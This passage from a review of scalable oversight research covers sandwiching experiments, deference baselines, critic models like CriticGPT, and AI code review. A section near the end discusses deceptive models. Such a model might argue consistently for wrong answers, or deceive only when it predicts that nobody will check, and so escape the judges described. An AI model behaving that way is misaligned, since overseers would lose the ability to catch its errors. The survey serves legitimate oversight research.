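In its best setting, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times and answered based on the version that a reward model scored highest. Novices working with the model scored about ten percentage points higher than this on both tasks, but well below the experts.

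Participants said that on MMLU they asked the model for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer would not sway them early on. They also reset the conversation and asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, to see whether the model contradicted itself. They came to trust its facts more than its arithmetic or its long arguments. On QuALITY, they said they asked for a quotation that contained the answer and then looked it up in the story.

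The model's help also made people more confident, and sometimes overconfident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, going from slightly below their accuracy to slightly above it. On 84 MMLU questions, the four participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right.

Bowman and colleagues list several reasons not to rely on their method for more capable models. Multiple-choice questions are unusually clear-cut, and the model had probably seen many in training. Participants learned the right answer after each decision, which real supervisors would not, although this feedback seems to have taught them little, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the task. Talking to a model may not draw out all the information it contains. Leaving out the two strongest participants made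 it harder to see cases where the model's help was useless. Participants sometimes accepted false claims because the model sounded confident and they knew too little to object.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Confirmation Bias* that participants may have answered the MMLU questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the others. This would be a simpler explanation for the MMLU results, although the results look like evidence that novices can find a model's mistakes by questioning it.

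Bowman's team shared the transcripts from its experiment and from a repeat with a stronger model. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. They did best when they sent no messages. The gap was wider in the repeat, with 3.6 messages for right answers and 5.8 for wrong ones. If cross-examination had produced the gains, one might expect longer conversations to go with better answers.

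A short calculation shows how far the simple strategy could go. Suppose a person knows a share k of the answers and defers on the rest to a model with accuracy a. If the questions the person knows are no easier or harder for the model than the others, then

pair's accuracy = k + (1 − k)a

If a person scores 57.2% on four-option questions and guesses when they don't know, they know about 43% of the answers. If they deferred on the rest to a model that is also right 57.2% of the time, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%, which is close to the participants' score of 75.4%.

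The pair's advantage over the model alone is k(1 − a), which shrinks as the model improves. The same person adds 18 points to the 57% model but only about 2 points to a model that is right 95% of the time. The person doesn't check the model's work under this strategy, so the model's errors go uncaught on questions where the person knows nothing.

This is only an illustration, and it probably overstates the simple strategy's score because it assumes independence, whereas people and models tend to find the same questions easy. If the model already knew most of what the participants knew, the strategy would have scored less than 76%, and some of the participants' score must have come from something else. The message counts are also inconclusive. People ask more about questions they find hard, so longer conversations would be associated with wrong answers even if the conversations helped.

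The explanation fits QuALITY less well. Conversation length was unrelated to accuracy there, and Recchia and colleagues point out that people who had no time to read the story would have known few answers. The same formula predicts 72% accuracy for QuALITY, but participants achieved 76.8%. Participants could also check a quotation against the story, which the model had not written. QuALITY is therefore better evidence that novices can check a model's work, at least when they have the text needed to answer the question.

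### The deference baseline

A judge who accepts every answer is right exactly as often as the model is. This accuracy is the *deference baseline*, and supervision improves on the model's answers only if it beats that figure. Suppose the judge corrects a share c of the model's wrong answers but also rejects a share s of its right ones. The judge's accuracy is then

a + (1 − a)c − as

The judge beats the baseline only if (1 − a)c is greater than as, where a is the model's accuracy, c is the rate at which the judge corrects wrong answers, and s is the rate at which the judge rejects right ones. This means c must be more than three times s if the model is right 75% of the time, and more than 19 times s if it is right 95% of the time. A judge who is much better than chance at telling good answers from bad can therefore still make a good model's answers worse.

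Many experiments avoid this test by design. Studies of debate often compare it with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an assigned answer that is correct in half the cases. A judge who always defers to the model then scores 50%, which is easy to beat. In *open consultancy*, the model argues for the answer it prefers, so a judge who always defers scores the same as the model would. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing against open consultancy because it is closer to how people use AI systems. They knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any method of scalable oversight had beaten open consultancy.

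Fabien Roger, the researcher who coined the term, meant a model that has also been trained to win the judge's approval. That would make the comparison even harder because, as the previous section showed, such training can make wrong answers more convincing.

### Chatting with GPT-3.5

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. They describe the earlier one in detail in an extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). In that experiment, 192 participants from the recruitment website Prolific each answered four two-option questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

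Participants first gave their own estimate of the answer. They then chatted with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, typically about seven minutes per question, and gave a new estimate. The instructions included tactics that had seemed to work for Bowman's participants, such as resetting the conversation and asking about single facts. Half the participants also read two arguments written by a model, one for each answer. Each participant answered four questions, which the researchers chose so that the model, when asked directly, got exactly three right.

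Participants were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% afterwards. Accepting the model's direct answers would have given them 75%, a statistically significant difference. Promising a £6 bonus to anyone whose questioning strategy proved useful to an AI made no difference.

The published numbers show that participants fell short because they lost more right answers than they gained. Each participant saw one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants (38%) answered it correctly. In the 576 cases where the model had been right, participants gave about 103 wrong answers (18%). At these rates, they would have improved on the answers of a model that was right less than about 68% of the time, which may help explain why Bowman's participants did well with a weaker model.

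Even the 72 successes overstate how well people caught errors. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 switched to supporting the right answer during the chat. Others came from luck, prior knowledge or outside help. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or did both.

Reading arguments for both answers seems to have helped a little. Participants who read them scored 73% and the others 69%, though the difference was not statistically significant. Those who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer and were clearly more accurate on the questions it had got wrong. The researchers had not planned the analysis of those questions, so it needs repeating. However, participants who read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall.

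It is unclear which model scored 75%. The extended paper says that participants talked to GPT-3.5, but one passage says GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, and another says GPT-4 wrote the arguments. If the 75% is GPT-4's score, participants were compared with a stronger model than the one they talked to. Other passages attribute the direct answers to GPT-3.5, which would make the comparison fair.

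The researchers also tried to turn good questioning into a method. They gave GPT-3.5 a transcript from each participant and told it to imitate that person's strategy on 72 new questions, of which it normally got 75% right. The best transcript raised this to 84.9%. That participant had held long conversations that led the model to reconsider its first answer. The gain seems to have come from giving the model more steps to correct itself, not from any special skill at spotting its errors.

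### Checking GPT-4 with a search engine

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time, better pay and access to the web, because seven minutes with a chatbot and no other source is a hard test for a novice. They recruited 106 freelancers in Britain, who over several weeks answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation. Participants read answers that GPT-4 had written in advance and did not chat with it. Of these answers, 75% were correct, and the instructions warned that they were usually right but sometimes wrong.

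For each question, participants gave an initial estimate, read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching online, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. In one Lojban item, participants compared two translations of the sentence "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The most important difference was between a word GPT-4 translated as "cry" and one it translated as "scream", and in the first two research questions GPT-4 told participants to look up these words.

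The research questions did not help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people who did not, so neither group beat the 75% they would have reached by deferring. Among the 67 people in the first round, those with the research questions did significantly worse. Among the 39 in the second round, who earned $15 for almost every correct answer, the two groups did not differ significantly.

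Part of the problem was that GPT-4's suggestions were mediocre. Experts who reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly thought that only 39% would lead a novice towards the right answer. Even among the suggestions that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was only 55%. The experiment is therefore a weak test of guided research in general. The next section covers help designed more carefully around what judges tend to miss.

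More worryingly, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and on average more confident still after 20 minutes of research. This happened even for wrong answers, and even when participants were paid to be accurate. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research did help somewhat.

Another ten people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they were right 73% of the time. Their scores varied much more than those of the people who saw the answers, with a standard deviation of 12 points instead of 4 to 6. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main groups, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. The group was small and was not randomly assigned, but its wider spread is what one would expect if seeing GPT-4's answers pulled both strong and weak participants towards the model's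 own accuracy.

### Automation bias and confirmation bias

Two psychological biases could produce these results. *Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. *Confirmation bias* is the more general tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to give it too much weight.

Recchia and colleagues think that seeing GPT-4's answer triggered confirmation bias. The participants' explanations fit this interpretation. Many said they found nothing against the answer and took that as evidence for it, even when they had understood little of what they read. One participant who could not understand a legal question wrote of having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

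Confidence in a wrong answer can also rise without bias. The participants knew GPT-4 was usually right. A careful person who searched for 20 minutes and found no objection would have some reason to trust the answer more, and would sometimes be wrong. To separate bias from reasonable trust, an experiment would have to ask people to research the same answer without knowing that a capable model had given it. Goulas and colleagues did something similar with the Greek teachers described earlier, and found that the AI label mattered for harsh grades but not for lenient ones.

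For supervision, the reason judges become more confident may matter less than the effect. If their confidence rises whether or not the answer is right, asking them to spend more time checking may make them surer without making them much more accurate. Recchia and colleagues therefore suggest that experiments report how extra time affects judges who start out believing a wrong answer.

A common precaution is to have people try a problem before they see the model's answer. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, which found that people work less well with an AI system if they see its answer first. Both experiments by Recchia and colleagues asked for the participant's own estimate first, but participants still did no better than the model. Perhaps people who know nothing about a subject aren't committed enough to their guesses to stick with them.

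Hiding the model's answer from judges may not work either, because they can often guess it. For example, if a company asks a team to find out whether its new model is trustworthy, the team already knows that the model would say yes, that it is usually right about other things, and that the company hopes for a good result. Recchia and colleagues recommend testing oversight methods on judges who have first seen the model's answer, since judges in practice will often already have a belief about what it is.

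### Do people and AI usually do worse together?

Studies of other tasks have also found poor results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of earlier studies of people working with AI. It covered 106 experiments and 370 comparisons, according to a summary by MIT Sloan. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

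According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, combining people with an AI system usually produced better results than either alone when the people were better than the system, but worse results than the system alone when the system was better. Combining them also tended to reduce performance on tasks that involved making a decision and improve it on tasks that involved creating something. Judging a more capable model's output is a decision task in which the AI is stronger, so it has both of the features associated with worse results.

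These averages come from studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so none of them used a current model. When Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, they found no overall loss or gain. The analysis gives a reason to expect trouble, but not a way to predict how a particular method of supervision will perform.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave novices specialist questions and let some of them use several leading models, while others had only the internet. Access to the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, after statistical adjustment, but the models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On one set of questions, the best model alone scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%. On another, the scores were 61% and 42%.

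There were exceptions. On one set, assisted novices and the average model both scored 41%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard exam questions, assisted novices scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. But a few participants had found some of the exam's questions online, which may explain part of that lead.

About 83% of the novices in this study tried to verify what the models told them, and half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Yet those who deferred more tended to do better. This is a dilemma for supervision, because deferring is the best way for a novice to score well when the model is usually right, but a novice who always defers will never catch a mistake.

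### Supervising work that has no single right answer

Most of these experiments used questions with fixed answers. Cotra had been more interested in open-ended tasks, such as giving advice or writing software, where people can't easily spell out what they want. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tried one such task. A model writes a product requirements document, which sets out what a finished website should do, for someone who wants the site but is not a software developer.

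A request such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform" leaves most decisions open. In Zhou and colleagues' method, a model breaks the job into a tree of smaller topics, such as the display rules within the site's visual design. For each topic, it asks the user to choose between options or rank them. Users can also reply that they don't care or don't know. The model records each preference and revises the remaining questions accordingly. When it has covered every topic, it writes the document.

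To score the results, the researchers built 37 target documents from real websites and split each into individual requirements, such as the ways users can log in. The score is the share of these requirements that the finished document meets.

| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no conversation | Free conversation | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
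| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

Structured questions gave the best score with all three models, but the size of the benefit varied. The paper's headline figure of a 54% improvement is Gemini's rise from 0.359 with free conversation to 0.554 with structured questions. Free conversation was a weak comparison for Gemini because it did worse than no conversation. Gemini's score was 19% higher with structured questions than with the coding tool, while Claude's rose by only 0.021.

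Models also played most of the human roles. In the main test, DeepSeek-R1 played the user and Qwen3 judged the documents. The researchers did check the simulated user against real ones and run a smaller test with people. But the simulated user could see the target document, so it could always express a definite preference, whereas real clients often find out what they want only when they see a draft.

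The study also tests a different part of supervision from the other experiments. A client knows best what their website is for, and the method helps them communicate it, but it doesn't help them notice that the finished site stores passwords unprotected. Breaking a large decision into small choices may still be useful for supervising capable models, because each choice needs less expertise than judging the whole. But the novices in the other experiments struggled because they didn't know the facts, and questions about their preferences would not have helped them.

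### Replacing the people with models

Experiments with people take weeks to set up, and each question can take a participant tens of minutes. *Artificial sandwiching* replaces the novice with a weaker model, so that researchers can try out a new method in a few hours. For example, a model that can process only a little text at a time could send questions to a model that has processed a whole book.

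The substitution creates a problem if the two models differ only in ability, because the weaker one's best strategy is then to ask the stronger one for the answer and accept it, which tests nothing. Researchers therefore have to make the stronger model mislead the weaker one at least some of the time. They can instruct it to defend a wrong answer, as experiments on debate do. In a game such as chess, they could have a strong program usually give good advice but occasionally suggest a subtly losing move, and then see whether a weaker program learns when to follow the advice.

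Artificial sandwiching is best suited to discarding methods that fail even under favourable conditions. It can't show that a method works for people, because a weak model may not be misled by the same things as a person. Recchia and colleagues cite several studies that found confirmation bias in language models too, so the two may share some weaknesses. But people get tired, have limited time and may be unwilling to contradict a machine with a good reputation, so researchers still have to test promising methods on them.

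### Deceptive models and tasks without experts

None of the models in these experiments was trying to deceive anyone. Participants often caught GPT-3.5's mistakes by asking related questions until it contradicted itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that this would probably not work on a competently deceptive model that gave consistent answers. It would also fail on an honest model whose wrong answers were consistent with each other.

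Researchers can make an experiment harder for the judge by telling the model to argue for a wrong answer. But a model trained to give truthful answers may argue for a falsehood badly, so catching it doesn't show that the judge could catch a model that is good at deceiving. The instructed model also misleads when researchers tell it to. Because somebody always checks the answers in a sandwiching experiment, the experiment could miss a model that deceives in pursuit of its own goals, but only when it predicts that nobody will check.

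The design also works only where researchers can establish the right answer, a limit it shares with the other tests against experts described earlier. Once a model outperforms every expert, the expert may be wrong when the two disagree. On some questions, such as moral ones, people disagree about what makes a good answer, and there may be no expert to appeal to.

Researchers could look for a trend by testing one method with a series of stronger models and harder questions. They could then measure whether its advantage over deference holds up or shrinks, as it does for a person who merely answers what they know. Recchia and colleagues stress that the questions have to get harder along with the models. Otherwise, judges may do well because they know the answers rather than because the method helps them evaluate the model's answers. A steady advantage would be encouraging, but using the method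 on questions that no expert can answer would still mean assuming that the trend continues.

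## Does critique assistance help people find errors?

Many participants in the sandwiching experiments searched for flaws in a wrong answer and found none. Critique assistance gives the judge a model-written list of possible flaws in the output. This should help when a flaw is easier to confirm than to find, as bugs in programs often are. People find more errors with such a list, but some of the listed flaws are false alarms. When the assistance includes the model's own answer, people can catch fewer of its mistakes than they would alone.

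### How a critic is trained and used

A critic is a language model trained to point out flaws in an answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) built one at OpenAI for summaries that cover a single aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They first trained a model to imitate summaries written by labellers, people paid to write and rate text. Labellers then marked which of the model's summaries had flaws and described the flaws. Once the model had learned to write such critiques, labellers judged whether its critiques were valid and helpful. The final model learned by imitation to summarise a text, estimate whether a summary was flawed, criticise it and predict how helpful the criticism would be.

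In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the kingdom is in a video game. Someone who had skimmed the story might miss this error, but could confirm the critique in seconds by searching for "Minecraft".

The judge sees the output next to the critic's list of possible flaws, checks each item, and accepts, edits or discards it. The benefit depends on how many of the real flaws the critic raises, how many false ones it adds, and how well the judge can tell them apart.

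### Summaries with a planted flaw

Saunders and colleagues asked labellers to find as many flaws as they could in summaries of fairly long passages. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques, ranked by predicted helpfulness, and could copy any of them into their own list with a click. They edited only 15% of the critiques they copied.

Labellers with the critiques found about 50% more flaws than labellers without them, and took little extra time. They criticised 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for the unassisted labellers, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but the assisted labellers also reported more flaws that they considered major or critical.

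A labeller who copies a false critique also adds to these counts, so the researchers ran a stricter test. They had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and record what it was. Other labellers then looked for flaws, and the writers checked their lists. Labellers with critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without. The writers considered 71% of the assisted labellers' criticisms valid, close to the 73% for unassisted labellers.

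The critic therefore made labellers' lists of criticisms longer without making them much less accurate. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. Invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, calculated from the same percentages. Labellers still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

The task was also fairly easy. It took people up to about ten minutes, and the instructions told them to read only as much of the passage as they needed. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a critic can direct a judge's attention than that it can make up for the judge's lack of expertise.

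### Flaws the model detects but does not describe

A critic can help only with flaws it puts into words. To see how much it leaves out, Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of choosing between a pair of model-written summaries of the same text. In one, they used the model's own estimate of whether each summary was flawed. In the other, the model criticised both summaries and a person judged how serious the criticisms were. If choosing by the estimates gives better summaries than choosing by the critiques, the estimates probably reflect flaws that the critiques don't mention.

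Choosing summaries by the estimates gave better results than choosing them by critiques, and the gap was about as wide for large models as for small ones. The size and direction of the gap depended on the task. The estimates also did better on logic puzzles, but critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions.

A gap doesn't prove that the model could have explained the problem. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might recognise the writing style of a labeller whose summaries tend to be poor, without detecting any particular mistake. A judge can do little with a quality estimate based on style, because it doesn't identify an error they can check.

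### CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family to review code. Their critic, CriticGPT, learned through RLHF instead of imitation:

1. A contractor takes a program written by ChatGPT, inserts a subtle bug and describes it as if they had caught it in a review. They check that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
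2. Models write several critiques of the altered program, and the contractor, who knows about the bug, ranks them.
3. A reward model learns to predict these rankings.
4. The critic learns by trial and error to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

Contractors can judge a critique by whether it identifies the planted bug. On ordinary low-rated code with no planted bug, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. Critic models trained only on unaltered programs did much worse in automated tests.

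One request was for a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", which would also allow access to "/safedir2". CriticGPT's review identified this security hole. It also included a warning that opening files only for reading might create vulnerabilities, which at best exaggerates a minor point.

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent 50 minutes on a review. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. On bugs that ChatGPT had made, raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the contractors' in 63% of comparisons. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to the contractors writing shorter reviews. The contractors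 also lacked knowledge of some programming libraries, and some bugs were hard to find.

CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. The researchers controlled this trade-off with a search that repeatedly makes the critic quote another piece of the code and comment on it. From 28 candidate critiques, the search picks the one with the highest value of

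reward model's score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. With a length bonus of 0.1 per comment, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the search picks the short critique. With a bonus of 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, so it picks the long one. Developers can therefore make reviews more complete or more cautious without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would produce the best training data.

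Contractors also worked with CriticGPT, starting from its comments and deleting, editing or adding to them. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones. These joint critiques covered serious problems more completely than those of contractors working alone, and about as completely as CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than the contractors' unaided ones.

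The researchers also tried a version of the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When the critic flagged a problem, people who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable because the 24% covers only flagged answers. Part of the difference may come from which answers the critic flagged, and part from people accepting false criticisms.

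An experiment in the paper's appendix was the most direct test of whether critiques lead to correct verdicts. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running the code. Seeing critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their choices. The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computing power, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce each pair of solutions, while the critic wrote only one critique of each. The critic was also an early version that did not use the search. Even so, the result matters because RLHF trains on verdicts, and the positive results mostly measured the quality of written reviews.

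### When extra warnings are worth it

Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are flawed. A judge working alone catches 8 of the flaws and rejects no sound outputs. A critic then reports 15 real flaws and 16 false ones, each in a different output. The judge relies on this list, accepting 80% of the real flaws and 25% of the false ones, and so catches 12 flaws but rejects 4 sound outputs.

The false approval rate falls from 60% to 40% with the critic, but the judge's accuracy doesn't change, so a study that reported only accuracy would show no benefit. The judge gets 88 outputs right alone (8 flawed and 80 sound) and 88 with the critic (12 flawed and 76 sound).

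Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Let r be the number of wrongly rejected sound outputs that would be as bad as approving one flawed output. The table includes a third option, rejecting every output the critic flags.

| Who decides | Flawed outputs approved | Sound outputs rejected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 12 | 0 | 12r |
| Judge with critic | 8 | 4 | 8r + 4 |
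| Critic alone | 5 | 16 | 5r + 16 |

The critic is worth using when r is greater than 1. When r is above 4, leaving the judge out would be better, because the judge discards three real flaws along with 12 false ones. A security hole in a bank's software might be thousands of times worse than a needless second look at sound code, whereas a slightly incomplete summary might be less of a problem than rewriting a good one. These totals also leave out the judge's time. At five minutes per warning, checking all 31 would take more than two and a half hours.

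The trade-off gets worse as flaws become rarer. If only 2 of the 100 outputs are flawed and all the rates stay the same, the critic helps the judge catch 0.4 more flaws on average but also leads it to reject 4.9 more sound outputs. A missed flaw would then have to be over 12 times as harmful as a false rejection for the critic to be worth using. A critic that is useful for checking a weak model may therefore need to raise far fewer false alarms to be useful for checking a better one.

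### Finding the right flaw

A critic can also correctly judge that an output is wrong but give the wrong reason. A judge who rejects the output for that reason reaches the right verdict by luck, and a developer who follows the critique would fix the wrong thing. To test for this, researchers need to know where the errors are.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is a group of datasets containing long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban. Experts marked which solutions or sentences were flawed and, for most of the datasets, explained the errors. A model must first classify the work as flawed or not, then identify the flaw. The table compares the best model with human experts at identifying flaws.

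| Material | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult medical exam questions | 80% | 34% |
| Surgery | 82% | 85% |
| Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict for a wrong reason | 40% | 26% |

The results come from 2025 models, so newer ones may do better. The 34% is for one clinician working alone, while several clinicians contributed to the answers that counted as correct. A model also graded whether each description matched the expert's, and its grades may have been biased toward some styles of explanation.

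The last row is the most worrying for critique assistance, because both models and programmers often overlooked a bad argument when they agreed with its conclusion. A judge may likewise accept a critic's mistaken explanation because the program really is broken. However, the low scores may partly reflect ambiguity, since the programmers often disagreed with each other.

Detecting an error and explaining it were also partly separate abilities. On science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but worse at saying what was wrong. Saunders and colleagues found a similar gap in 2022. *FindTheFlaws* tests critics without human judges, though, so it doesn't show how much their explanations would help a person.

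### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Other studies have given judges a model's evidence, reasoning or candidate answers instead of a list of flaws. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these kinds of help at Google DeepMind. Judges decided whether a sentence from a Gemini answer was accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted passages, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

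The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

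Jain and colleagues then gave new groups of people different parts of the fact-checker's output. On the 280 uncertain sentences, people with no help scored 69.3% individually. People who saw the search results and quoted passages, but no reasoning or verdict, scored 73.3%. No other form of help produced a significant improvement.

Showing people only the fact-checker's evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker was right and did not reduce it when the fact-checker was wrong. A quotation from a website can still be useful even if the model drew the wrong conclusion from it. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict did best when the fact-checker was right, with 84–86% correct, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong.

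When people with this evidence judged the uncertain sentences by majority vote, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Practice may explain part of this gain, because anyone from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, practised people working without assistance brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. By then, the evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing people the full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

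The benefit was much smaller across a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues used questions on general knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. Giving people the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, too small a difference for the study to detect reliably. On a subset of uncertain questions, people who saw the model's two most likely answers scored 38.3%, compared with 28.4% without help. Most of this gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. On questions the model had answered incorrectly, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

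Xu and colleagues also had the model divide each question into smaller ones and pass those it was unsure about to people. This failed completely on tests of deception. Given a gardening conversation in which an AI system might be deceiving the user, the model had people check the gardening advice but not whether the system was deceptive. A critic's list of flaws can fail in the same way if it covers every detail but misses the purpose of the review.

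*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger successor, found a clearer loss. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions relevant to supervising AI, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Some people saw three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale, in random order so that they couldn't tell which answer the model preferred.

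| Panels of three people | All questions | Questions Claude Sonnet got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| Three candidate answers | 61.7% | 20.6% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. Dividing questions into parts with Gemini's help had a similar effect, reducing accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong from 36.2% to 21.8%. On detailed unsafe plans, people recognised the danger 89.7% of the time without help, but only 81.2% with the candidate answers and 84.9% with the divided questions. Shi and colleagues caution that the groups were not designed to establish cause and effect, but the results are consistent with Jain and colleagues' experiments.

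These studies did not test critics. Unlike a candidate answer, which supports an output, a critique gives reasons to doubt it. But it is still a model's opinion, and a judge who can't check it can only accept or ignore it. The results suggest that critiques are more useful when they point to something checkable, such as a failing line of code or a source that contradicts the claim.

### Code review in real use

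Code review is probably the most common everyday use of AI critics. Programmers submit changes to a project as a pull request, and someone else comments on it before the changes are merged. In the November talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025), who also worked on CriticGPT, reports that a model reviews every internal pull request at OpenAI and that more than 80% of developers' reactions to its comments are positive. He also reports that the model reviews code much better when it can see the whole project instead of only the changed lines.

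OpenAI tuned its code reviewer to avoid false alarms, even if it missed some bugs, so that developers would keep trusting it. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's account, reports that developers inside the company changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer also checked more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

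Earlier tools did worse. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) examined tools that comment automatically on GitHub projects. Programmers changed their code after 60% of valid comments by people, but after only 0.9–19.2% of valid comments by AI, depending on the tool. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), four of nine developers at the telecoms company said that an AI reviewer saved them time. Others complained that its comments were wrong or focused on irrelevant code.

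These rates show how often programmers found comments worth acting on, but not how many serious bugs the reviewer missed or whether the programmers would have found the same problems themselves. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which AI reviews helped expert developers find more minor problems but no more serious ones. The reviews neither saved time nor made the developers more confident. This suggests that a human reviewer's attention can shift to whatever the critic mentions, which is a problem if the critic mostly mentions minor issues. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI reviews of AI-written code mostly concerned style.

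In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid. However, 79% also use AI to understand the changes or guide their review, so their checks may not be fully independent of AI.

### Does the critic share the author's blind spots?

A critic built from the same model as the author might miss the author's mistakes. This is a current concern, since OpenAI uses the same model to write and review code. But when Saunders and colleagues used one model to write and criticise summaries, its critiques still helped people find flaws in the summaries. A model, like a person, may overlook a problem while writing but notice it when asked to look for problems.

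CriticGPT's main tests cannot show how many bugs it misses. People inserted one set of bugs, which may differ from the ones models make. The other set contained ChatGPT's own bugs, but only those that a person had already caught. Neither set included natural bugs that both people and models tend to miss, the ones that matter most for supervision. The programming competition comes closer to testing for these, because a full set of tests identified which solution was wrong, and the critic did not help there. Using a different model as the critic might reduce the overlap between the mistakes one model makes and those the critic misses, depending on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

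### Can the judge recognise an invented flaw?

If the judge in the worked example accepted 80% of the false flaws as well as 80% of the real ones, they would reject about 13 sound outputs instead of 4. The critic would then be worth using only if missing a flaw were more than 3.2 times as bad as rejecting a sound output.

The evidence on summaries is fairly reassuring, since people's criticisms were about as accurate with help as without it. Contractors working with CriticGPT also removed some of its false alarms. But other contractors decided which bugs were invented, and they might have been wrong about obscure claims. The people who received help also knew enough to do the task without it. A novice reviewing specialist work would be less able to judge the criticisms, especially if the critic had learned through RLHF to write convincing ones. Planting bugs in the training data reduces this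 risk, because the person ranking the critiques can check them against the known bugs.

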